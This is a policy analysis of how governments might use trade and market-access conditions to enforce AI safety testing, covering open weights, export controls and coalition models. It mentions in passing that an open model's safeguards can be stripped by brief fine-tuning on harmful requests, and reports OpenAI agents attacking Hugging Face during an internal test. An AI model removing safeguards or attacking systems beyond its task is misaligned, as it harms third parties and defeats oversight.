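American companies have also had to ask for exceptions. Ford sought permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus from China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). In June 2026 BIS began letting suppliers apply for approval, so that any carmaker without Chinese or Russian owners can use an approved product without a separate permit. Congress may go further. In December lawmakers of both parties agreed on a bill that would ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other adversaries, with the bans starting in January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026).

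A government could use the same kind of declaration for AI, but it would have to cover different facts. The American rule is mainly about who made the software, which a carmaker can establish from its contracts. For a safety condition, the carmaker would also need evidence that the model had passed its tests. It would have to keep the declaration up to date too, because a car that sends a driver's questions to a model on a remote server can switch to another model the day after it clears customs.

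A condition on built-in AI may be easiest to enforce for medical devices. Makers of all but the simplest devices already have to give a regulator or certifying body technical evidence before they can sell them. As part of that review, the body could ask which model a scanner uses and refuse approval if the maker could not show the model's test results.

### Proving which model someone used

Much of the AI used to produce traded goods and services leaves no trace in them. A consultancy in Dubai might draft a market study with an untested model and email it to a client in Berlin. The client receives ordinary text, perhaps half rewritten by an editor. To enforce a condition on the model, a regulator would need to find out how the consultancy produced the study.

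American law on forced labour shows what this kind of tracing requires. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour. Customs can detain a shipment it suspects is covered. To get it released, the importer must show either that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or, with clear and convincing evidence, that they were made without forced labour.

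For a cotton shirt, the importer may need purchase orders, invoices, shipping papers and production records from the farm, the spinning mill, the weaver and the sewing factory. Customs has detained thousands of shipments and released a large share of them, mostly because importers showed that the law did not apply to the goods. It has hardly ever accepted that goods covered by the law's presumption of forced labour were made without it. In practice, companies comply by keeping Xinjiang out of their supply chains.

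A regulator could apply a similar presumption to AI, much as the EU's carbon scheme charges the highest rate for materials of unknown origin. But even an honest consultancy would have trouble finding good evidence of which model it had used.

Invoices would show that the consultancy paid for a tested model, but not that it used the model for this study. The provider's logs might show that the consultancy's staff sent requests on the right days. A provider could also digitally sign each answer, which would prove that its model wrote a particular passage. None of this would rule out that someone also used an untested model. Shirt importers have a similar problem, but a given weight of cloth needs a roughly predictable amount of cotton, so customs can compare what a factory bought with what it sold. Customs can't make that comparison for a market study, because the number of chatbot queries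 it takes isn't predictable.

Testing the finished product would not help much either. Laboratories can test cotton for chemical traces that suggest where it grew. The nearest equivalent for AI is "fingerprinting", in which a tester compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. This requires access to the running model, so it could work on a chatbot or a car's voice assistant but not on a report or a drug made with AI's help.

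Even with access, fingerprinting gives uncertain results. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 24 model offerings from three of the unofficial resellers. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. One model answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through its developer's API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers stress that a match with a different model suggests a swap but does not prove one, and that a service that passes could change its model later. Buyers of AI services therefore can't be sure which model they are getting or prove it to a customs officer.

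### Strong and weak points

Enforcement is strongest against paid services sold to companies with assets in the regulating state. A bank, for example, has auditors, a legal department and a regulator. If the law forbids it to use an untested model, it will ask its suppliers for proof of testing and write the requirement into its contracts, wherever those suppliers are. The state can fine the bank even if it has no power over the developer. Car and device makers are in a similar position, because they need permission to sell and can demand information from their suppliers.

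Individuals are much harder to police. Someone with a VPN and a foreign payment card can buy an untested service, and few governments would prosecute them for everyday use. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does not need a provider, a payment firm or an app store. Small resellers can disappear and reopen under another name. AI used early in a supply chain, for instance by a chemist choosing which drugs to test, may leave no evidence outside the laboratory's records.

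These gaps matter less for a developer's decision to comply than for the harm that remains. A developer that earns most of its revenue in the regulated market from companies stands to lose that revenue if it doesn't comply, even if every individual customer evades the rule. A condition enforced only against companies can therefore persuade it to test its model. If it sells that model everywhere, people who evade the rule will also get the tested model. If it keeps a separate version for the regulated market, anyone with a VPN can still reach the other version, and a criminal looking for help with a cyberattack has more reason than most people to do so.

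## What can a border condition do once model weights are public?

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes the weights of an untested model on Monday, and the European Commission orders the model off the market on Friday. The laboratory can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies people have already saved, and any of those people can share the file.

Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide by August 2026, according to a report from a government press conference (吴, 2026, *我国人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*). That figure probably includes many automatic and repeated downloads, so there are far fewer users. A recall would still have to reach a great many computers, and nobody has a list of their owners.

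Publication also weakens the threat of exclusion. In the earlier comparison of profits, a developer stays in a regulated market only if its revenue there exceeds the cost of complying. A developer that gives its model away might earn 1 in Europe from paid hosting and support but face compliance costs of 5, so it would stop selling there. If the model were closed, this exit would keep the untested version away from most residents, but with published weights, Europeans can go on using it free of charge.

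### Companies still within reach

The largest open models need hardware that few people own. A model with two trillion parameters needs about two terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which is more than 14 of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold. Most businesses that want such a model will rent access from a cloud company that hosts it, and the regulator can order that company to stop. But a model with 8 billion parameters fits on a good laptop, so controlling hosts works better for the strongest open models than for small ones.

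A border condition can also apply to a company that builds an open model into a product, if it sells that product in the regulated market. The company has the model's weights, so it can run tests on the model and tell a regulator exactly which version it uses. A company that rents a closed model through an API can do neither with certainty.

Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page or refuse downloads from a particular country. This makes the model harder to find, but other repositories may be outside the regulator's reach, and people can share the weights directly.

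Finally, the developer may have another business to protect. Meta gave away its Llama models but earned about 165 billion dollars in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would have cost Meta nearly 5 billion dollars. A laboratory that only publishes models has no such income for the regulator to threaten. The same condition can therefore influence a conglomerate but not a specialist laboratory, even if their models are equally dangerous.

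### What open models escape under the AI Act

A free download in Europe counts as placing a model on the EU market, but the provider of an open model is exempt from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need an authorised representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because weights do not reveal what a developer trained on.

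To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*). The Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that allow only research use or that require very large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama probably does not qualify.

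The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Public information can reasonably replace paperwork for an ordinary model, but not for one that might help someone attack a power grid, because publishing the weights neither shows whether the model has that ability nor makes it less dangerous. The developer of an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must therefore do the same evaluation and risk reduction as the developer of a closed one. This matters for Chinese developers because their largest models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites.

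A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act says this notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, since compliance may be harder after release. Once the weights are public, a duty to protect them from theft is pointless, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will struggle to report serious incidents. The AI Office can ask the developer to withdraw the model, but only from the places that it and the developer can reach.

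The developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU, in which case they pass to any company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market. A closed-model developer that excludes the EU gives up European revenue, while an open-model developer may only need to add a sentence to its licence, and its model still reaches Europe.

A small company in Lyon that wanted to use such a model in a customer-service tool would have to take on those duties, including evaluation if the model poses systemic risk, so it would probably choose a different model. The rule can keep excluded models out of products that law-abiding companies sell, but it does nothing about people who run the models for their own use.

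A company that adapts an open model becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Adapting a model usually takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone can therefore remove a model's safeguards, for example by briefly training it on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, without taking on a provider's duties.

### Meta's European exclusion

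Meta tried a territorial exclusion before the guidelines existed. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, which included text-only models and larger ones that could also interpret images. The licence withheld rights to the image models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had earlier said it was holding such models back because Europe's regulatory environment was unpredictable. It used the same clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because every Llama 4 model could interpret images, the exclusion applied to the whole family.

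Meta's exclusion made an exception for end users of products that contained the models, so an American company could build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, while a French rival could not legally build the same app. The exclusion therefore did little to keep the model from the European public and mostly disadvantaged European developers. Anyone in Europe could still get a copy from somebody else, though a company that did so would have risked a claim from Meta.

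Meta excluded European licensees from Llama 4 but expressly allowed European end users. That exception would also make it hard for Meta to rely on the guidelines, which require a developer to exclude use in the EU market, including in products meant for it. If an American company brought a Llama 4 product to Europe, the Commission could argue that Meta was still the model's provider, though nobody has tested this argument. A developer that wanted to be sure of escaping the Act would have to forbid those products too, and then decide whether to enforce the ban against companies that have paid it nothing.

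### Why developers open some models and not others

The Act's exemption for open models might lead more developers to publish their weights. Qiu and colleagues study such incentives with a game between two companies. A "generalist" creates a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A "specialist" adapts the model to a particular field, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets the threshold θ at which a model counts as open and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

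The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses its level of openness, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improvements. Openness brings the generalist a better reputation and lets it leave the cost of running the model to others. But it earns less from licences and subscriptions, and preparing a strong model for release costs more than preparing a weak one. The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when

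p = θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist's work, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which is also the revenue it earns. The generalist's share of that revenue from a closed model is δ. Per unit of performance, the generalist's reputation is worth ε and running the model costs c. If the penalty p is below this threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed.

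If δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the specialist adds nothing, so that α₀ and α₁ are both 1, a closed model earns the generalist 0.49 without regulation. With an openness threshold of 0.2, the penalty has to exceed about 0.27, more than half of those earnings, before the generalist opens the model to that level. A smaller penalty costs the generalist money without making the model more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the generalist withdraws the model.

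Qiu and colleagues predict that developers will keep strong models closed, because those models earn enough without a specialist's improvements, and will at least partly open weaker ones. This fits Google's practice of releasing less capable open models alongside its best closed ones. A suitable threshold and penalty can leave both the developer and the specialist better off when the model is weak. When it is strong, regulation can at most shift money from the developer to the specialist.

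The game leaves out borders, foreign developers and harm from misuse, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that regulators must also consider safety. But it suggests why access conditions have so little influence on open developers. A developer slightly behind the leaders opens its model mainly to win users and a reputation, and it can win both outside the market that sets the conditions. ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies giving up revenue for global adoption and brand recognition. The game also suggests that the AI Act's exemption, which mostly saves paperwork, is too small to make a leading developer publish its best model.

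### How much time a condition on closed models buys

If open models always trail closed ones, a condition that works only on closed models still protects people until open models catch up. Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that closed models were ahead by several months. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and ChinaTechNews reported in July 2026, in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, that Chinese developers were still closing the gap with American ones.

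Suppose a closed model becomes the first that can find serious flaws in banking software, and a market-access condition makes its developer block requests to do so before release in January. If open models trail closed ones by three months, an open model with the same ability may appear in April, with no block or one that users can remove. The condition would then have delayed public access to this ability by about three months. That delay does little good unless people use it, for example to fix the banks' software.

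A developer can give defenders more time by granting them access before the public. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A few months' delay is much less useful for an ability that defenders cannot quickly counter, such as help with making a pathogen.

An average lag can also mislead regulators. An open model may match the best closed models at programming but trail them badly at other tasks, and only the lag in dangerous abilities matters for an access condition. A regulator could measure that lag directly by running the same tests on each new open model.

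### American measures short of a ban

The American government has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models but has so far avoided a general ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews, citing Axios. Officials also considered warning businesses about the models' security, and drafted a rule that would have used supply-chain powers against the models. Another proposal would have required American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised them. None of these went ahead, because other officials feared the effect on innovation.

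By July 2026 several of those officials had left. The administration now favoured government purchasing rules, public warnings and the threat of adding companies to the Entity List, which one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Concern then grew about "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not listed any developer of open models over distillation by mid-October.

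The department did use the list in November, adding a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six other companies in Southeast Asia. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that Alibaba denies this. Alibaba also publishes the Qwen family of open models, but the listing did not concern them.

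Even a listing aimed at open models might not keep them out. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company with controlled products, and officials normally refuse it, according to Tom's Hardware in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The list therefore restricts what the developer receives, not the weights it releases. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Amazon's American cloud service offers its models. ChinaTechNews seems to overstate the effect when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology, though a listing may deter cautious customers.

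The United States has gone further in restricting what Chinese developers need to build new models. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that would give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other measures.

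American developers are tightening access too. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards in October against the large-scale copying of its models' abilities. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two efforts together as a serious threat to Chinese developers. If they succeed, they will widen the gap between open and closed models, so a condition on closed models will protect for longer. They will not affect models that are already public, and they slow Chinese developers whether or not those developers test their models.

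### What the exporting state can do

An importing state encounters an open model only after its release, but the developer's own government can act before then by questioning staff, delaying the release and punishing a company that ignores it. The US government used this power over Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, and China's draft export controls would give its government a similar power over Chinese models, including open ones.

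The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. As of 20 October, ChinaTalk reports, no released Chinese model was estimated to have met the calculation test, and only four since mid-2024 had passed two trillion parameters (Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models). The ranking test could cover many more, since the draft names no ranking body. A developer could avoid the size test by building a model slightly below two trillion parameters.

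Under China's proposed rules, whether a covered model needs a licence depends on how it leaves the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describe the proposal.

| How a covered model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or online software | No export licence |
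| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence |
| New open release | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights or papers already public | Exempt |

The commerce ministry says that automatic licences would essentially let companies export as soon as they file (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Registration under the interim system has been quick so far. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is unclear what the expedited process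 will mean in practice.

For now, the draft would give Beijing a record of open releases and a way to stop them, though its stated policy is to do so rarely. A licence would not show that anyone had tested the model. The criteria for a developer's core technology are size, computing power and rank, and ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The proposed outright bans are closer to safety rules. One covers AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

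The draft could also change which models developers release openly. If licences for weights became slow or uncertain, a developer might offer its best model only through an API, which needs no licence. That would help an importing state, because the model would again have a provider with customers and revenue to lose. In the short term, though, the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk points out. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

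### Checks on hosts, chips and releases

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Commercial hosts are the easiest chokepoint to regulate. Because the weights are public, a regulator can download a model and test it without the developer's help, then publish a list of approved files with a short code calculated from each one. A host can calculate the code for its own copy and check it against the list to confirm that it has exactly the version the regulator tested. One set of tests would serve every host and every company that builds on the model.

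But changing a single parameter changes the code, and companies adapt open models constantly. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test, or approve adapted versions based on their makers' claims. Duties on hosts also raise the cost of open models compared to closed ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and critics fear the American proposals would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator could partly answer this objection by paying for the tests itself and limiting them to the few most capable models. The regulator would still miss a criminal who runs a private copy or rents chips in another country.

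Checks built into chips could in principle reach private copies. A chip could be designed to run a large model only if it had a valid digital signature from an approved tester, much as games consoles run only approved games. But chips already in use have no such check and will last for years. A chip carries out arithmetic with no information about what the numbers are for, so the check would have to recognise a model even if someone had disguised it or split it up. Whoever controlled the signatures could decide which models anyone may run, and governments might use that power for censorship. Chipmakers outside the scheme could sell chips without the check.

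Requiring tests before publication addresses the central problem, which is that the weights may be impossible to withdraw afterwards. The tests would have to cover what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. A developer could also release the model in stages, offering it through an API for a few months and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appeared. During those months, regulators abroad could test the model, and the developer could still correct or withdraw it. Advocates of open models would object that delays help closed rivals. A staged release might also miss an ability that users discover a year later.

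The greater difficulty is that only the developer's own government can reliably enforce such a requirement. An importing state can impose it on a company like Meta, which has a large business to lose, but a laboratory with no sales abroad can ignore it. Certifying countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, would give importing states some leverage over that laboratory's government if the standards required tests before any open release, because the country's exporters of cars, cloud services and phones could lose sales. But to use that leverage, importing states would have to give up those companies' products to punish the release of a file that their own residents may already have.

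## When do access conditions stop leakage between competing states?

A developer can afford to refuse an access condition if it loses few sales by refusing, or if its own government makes up the loss. A simple mathematical model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how large a group of states would have to be to overcome both obstacles.

### Coalition size, escape and state support

Suppose a developer could earn 100 a year worldwide, of which m would come from a coalition of states that apply the same access condition. The coalition sets a process condition, so the developer has to comply everywhere, at a cost of c, or refuse. If it refuses, it keeps only the coalition customers it can still serve through resellers, foreign branches and similar routes. The escape share, e, is the fraction of the coalition's demand that it keeps this way. Its home government may also pay it an amount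 S for refusing. The two options earn:

- Complying: 100 − c
- Refusing: 100 − m(1 − e) + S

The developer therefore complies when m(1 − e) is larger than c + S.

In the earlier comparison of profits, complying worldwide cost the developer 13, made up of 5 for meeting the condition and 8 in lost sales abroad. With c still at 13, m at 20 and no government payment, the developer loses 14 by refusing if e is 0.3, so it complies. If e is 0.5, it loses only 10, so it refuses until the coalition grows enough for m to reach 26. If e is 0.3 but the government offers 10 for refusing, m has to reach about 33 before the developer complies.

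| Escape share | m needed with no state support | With support of 10 | With support of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 23 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 33 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 46 | 86 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 77 | Impossible |

Some of the other figures are also impossible in practice, because a state that pays its developer to refuse will not be in the coalition. If the developer earns 40 at home, m cannot exceed 60, and support of 30 then defeats the condition even when e is 0.3.

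Better enforcement can substitute for extra members, and it helps more when the developer has state support. Cutting e from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the required m by 7 points without state support and by 13 points when support is 10.

Holding c at 13 slightly understates the pull of a large coalition, because part of that cost is sales lost to untested rivals outside the coalition, and those losses shrink as the coalition grows. Accounting for this lowers the threshold from 26 to 25 without support, and from 33 to about 31 with it.

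The value of m also differs between developers. A company that earns 95 of its 100 outside the coalition has an m of 5, however rich the coalition is, and refuses even if e is zero.

Besides cash, a government can support a developer with contracts, cheap computing power or a home market closed to foreign rivals. It can also fine a developer that follows foreign rules, which has the same effect as paying it to refuse. Few governments would spend much to protect one of several dozen chatbot companies. But if a government's armed forces use a developer's models, or it regards the developer as the country's best hope of leading in AI, it may value that developer at far more than the developer could earn abroad.

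Access conditions should therefore work on commercial developers with large sales in the coalition, but not on developers that a state supports for strategic reasons. Even a purely commercial developer may refuse to comply if c is high enough. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws. China was an enormous market, but both companies would probably have lost a good deal of trust elsewhere if they had censored users there.

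### What remains when every seller complies

Even if the coalition is large enough and every developer that sells there complies, some leakage continues in third markets, the countries outside the coalition. In the earlier example, testing removed 60 units of expected harm and untested foreign models added back 15, so leakage was a quarter. If 9 of those 15 units came from sales inside the regulated market and 6 from sales in third markets, full compliance at the border would remove only the 9, and leakage would fall to a tenth.

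How much leakage remains depends on the kind of condition. A product condition lets a foreign developer keep selling an untested version in third markets. A process condition prevents this for developers that sell in both the coalition and third markets, but it does not affect developers that sell only in third markets, which are worth 80 when m is 20. The industry could then split into developers that comply and sell everywhere, and cheaper or faster ones that never enter the coalition's market.

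Access conditions also fail to stop internal use, because it involves no sale for the coalition to forbid. A developer can use its best model only internally, to write software, trade securities or build the next model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test. Virkkunen has warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

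A coalition could make the sale of any product conditional on how the company handles all its models, including the ones it never sells. But this raises c. If the added duties delay the developer's own research and cost it another 5, complying costs 18 while refusing still costs 14, so a developer that would have accepted the narrower condition refuses. The coalition then gets no tests of the internal models and loses the tests of the models on sale. A state laboratory that sells nothing has an m of zero, so conditions on sales cannot influence it.

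### Climate clubs

Economists have studied how large a penalty must be to bring reluctant states into an agreement mainly in relation to climate change. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He chose a uniform tariff, unlike Europe's carbon border charge, because its purpose is to make joining worthwhile, and a charge on carbon alone falls on too little trade to do that. This fits Clausing and colleagues' finding that most outsiders still gain by staying out.

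Nordhaus tested tariffs on nonmembers in a simulation of climate coalitions among 15 regions. Without tariffs, no coalition that made more than minimal cuts was stable, because each region benefited from the others' cuts whether or not it made its own. At a target price of 25 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At 100 dollars, tariffs of up to 10 percent were not enough for broad participation, so a stricter standard needs a larger penalty.

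One advantage of a uniform tariff for AI is that it would put pressure on the government that pays for a developer's refusal to comply. Suppose a government spends 10 to keep its developer from complying, and its country exports goods worth 500 to the coalition. If the exporters absorbed a 3 percent tariff in full, it would cost the country 15, more than the developer would have lost by complying. Customs officers would not have to detect AI in the goods, so the escape share would not matter.

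The comparison is weaker in other respects. Members have a reason to keep a small tariff in place because it raises revenue and can push foreign sellers to lower their prices. Banning a foreign model raises no revenue and deprives the members' own hospitals and businesses of it. Members can roughly check a carbon price by looking at what companies pay, but the quality of another government's safety tests is harder to check. A country that leaves its carbon untaxed gains somewhat cheaper energy, whereas a government that lets its developers skip safety tests may hope for a military lead, which a tariff of a few percent is unlikely to outweigh.

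### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have already used trade penalties successfully in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and aerosol cans that damage the ozone layer. They also agreed to ban imports of CFCs from non-members and, later, imports of products containing them. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

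In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban changed countries' incentives. Without the ban, a country would have done best by staying out, since it would still benefit from the repaired ozone layer and could attract the factories that members were closing. With the ban, a country that stayed out lost more trade each time another country joined. Once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too, so members rarely had to carry out the threat.

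The model of AI developers has a tipping point too. Suppose the world has ten countries, each home to one developer that earns 10 in every country, and each government cares only about its own developer's profits. With a compliance cost c of 13 and e at 0.3, a developer that doesn't comply loses 7 for each member country that excludes it. A coalition of two is unstable, because a government that left would cost its developer 7 but save it 13 in compliance costs. A coalition of three is stable, because leaving would cost the developer 14. The seven developers outside then lose 21 each, which is more than the cost of complying, so their governments join as well. If e is 0.5, the smallest stable coalition has four members.

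No government wants to act first, because acting alone costs its developer 13 and gains the government nothing. The Montreal Protocol solved this problem with a participation clause, which let a country ratify knowing that the treaty would not bind it until enough others had ratified too. An agreement on AI tests could use a similar clause, with a threshold based on shares of the AI services market.

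Barrett also credits the payments. Developing countries had ten extra years to make the cuts. From 1990 a fund covered their additional costs, so they could afford to join rather than face the penalty for staying out.

Several of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol are missing for AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion. No comparable estimate exists for AI safety tests. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas an AI developer has no substitute to sell for a model that fails its tests. The largest CFC-producing countries joined early, so members could do without CFCs from outsiders. An AI coalition that lacked the United States and China would have much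 more trouble replacing their models.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban had a gap that would be much wider for AI. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided that this was not feasible. They could tolerate the gap because so much of the trade was in the gases themselves or in goods that contained them. A consultant's report written with an untested model is likewise made with the restricted product but does not contain it, and such uses may make up a large part of AI's value.

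### What formal models of an AI race add

No published formal model appears to combine AI safety standards with trade penalties. The nearest work, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which developers race to be first with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, the longer a developer spends on safety research, the more likely its AI is to be safe when released.

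An example with invented numbers shows the problem. The prize is worth V if the AI turns out to be safe, and there is an 80 percent chance of that. The leader takes 80 percent of the prize and the follower takes the rest. If the AI is unsafe, each loses 100. Only the leader's payoff includes a cost of 10 for building it. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: 0.64V − 30
- Follower: 0.16V − 20

Leading is better than following once V is above about 21, but the leader expects a net gain only if V is above about 47. Between those values, both developers race although both expect to lose. At a V of 30, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2. Kapelko follows Tan in calling this interval the "Suicide Region". The possible harm does not deter either developer, because it is the same for both whoever goes first.

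Tan's remedies include making developers liable for the harm and splitting the gains equally between leader and follower. Kapelko objects that these remedies all need an authority with power over every developer, and no such authority exists. The alternative is a voluntary broker that arranges for developers to share computing power, data and research. For each deal, the broker charges a fee equal to the expected harm added by faster progress, and spends it on safety research. This raises the chance that the AI is safe, eventually by enough to eliminate the interval.

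Kapelko proves that this happens in finite time if the research the fund pays for does little to make AI more capable. If much of that research does make AI more capable, arranging more deals will not solve the problem. The result also assumes that developers gain far more from sharing than they pay in fees, which may not hold for rivals that guard their methods as trade secrets. The broker's only sanction is to exclude developers that bypass it from later deals, and like an access condition, this works only on developers that want what they would lose.

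Kapelko does not consider access conditions, but one can be added to the example as a cost to a developer that deploys first without testing. If that developer would lose sales worth 14, leading is better than following only when V is above 50, instead of 21. If its government pays back 10 of the 14, the threshold falls to about 29. A condition can therefore delay a race, but state support undoes most of the delay. The lost sales may hardly affect the decision of a developer that wants the model for its own use or its government's.

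### Four possible international outcomes

Lancieri and colleagues treat the contest more broadly, as a "global" game between governments and companies that can end in four ways. The last column of the table restates each outcome in terms of the coalition model.

| Outcome | What happens | In the coalition model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Each state makes its own rules and tolerates some arbitrage | States accept a high e, and compliance is cheap |
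| Harmonisation | States align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition | The coalition covers most of the market |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market's rules become the world standard | A single state has a large enough m |
| Global fragmentation | Companies make separate products or abandon markets | S is high, and states' rules conflict |

Companies may press for harmonisation when separate rules become expensive. Lancieri and colleagues cite merger control as a precedent, where bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped bring national rules closer. Companies and governments both thought it too costly that a single country could block a large international merger. But that cooperation has begun to break down as governments give more weight to industrial policy and strategic autonomy.

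Lancieri and colleagues expect the same pressures to be stronger for AI, because governments connect it with national security, economic sovereignty and support for domestic industry. A government that regards its own AI as essential will accept the smaller markets and slower innovation that fragmentation brings. China already strictly controls training data and foreign AI systems. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's order of January 2025 as a decision to align American rules with the interests of American developers, and they expect China to see it as confirming its own approach.

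Lancieri and colleagues forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which states would insist on independence in the areas that matter most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it brings clear economic gains. Groups of allied countries might align their rules to recover some of the economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues most fear that the world will harmonise on companies' terms, with weak rules everywhere.

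The events of 2026 fit the forecast for chips and model weights, where China and the United States have both proposed or adopted new controls. They fit less well for safety testing. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code despite their government's hostility, probably because it required little beyond what they already did. In the coalition model's terms, c was low enough that even a modest m was sufficient. Fragmentation may therefore be most likely where a rule covers something a government wants to control, and least likely where it calls for tests that companies would run anyway.

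### Europe's search for a larger coalition

The EU cannot count on its own market to enforce anything more demanding. If the EU accounts for 15 percent of a developer's revenue, near the bottom of Siegmann and Anderljung's range, and complying everywhere costs 13 percent, the developer will refuse to comply unless e is below about 0.13. Keeping e that low would be difficult because small resellers can operate so easily.

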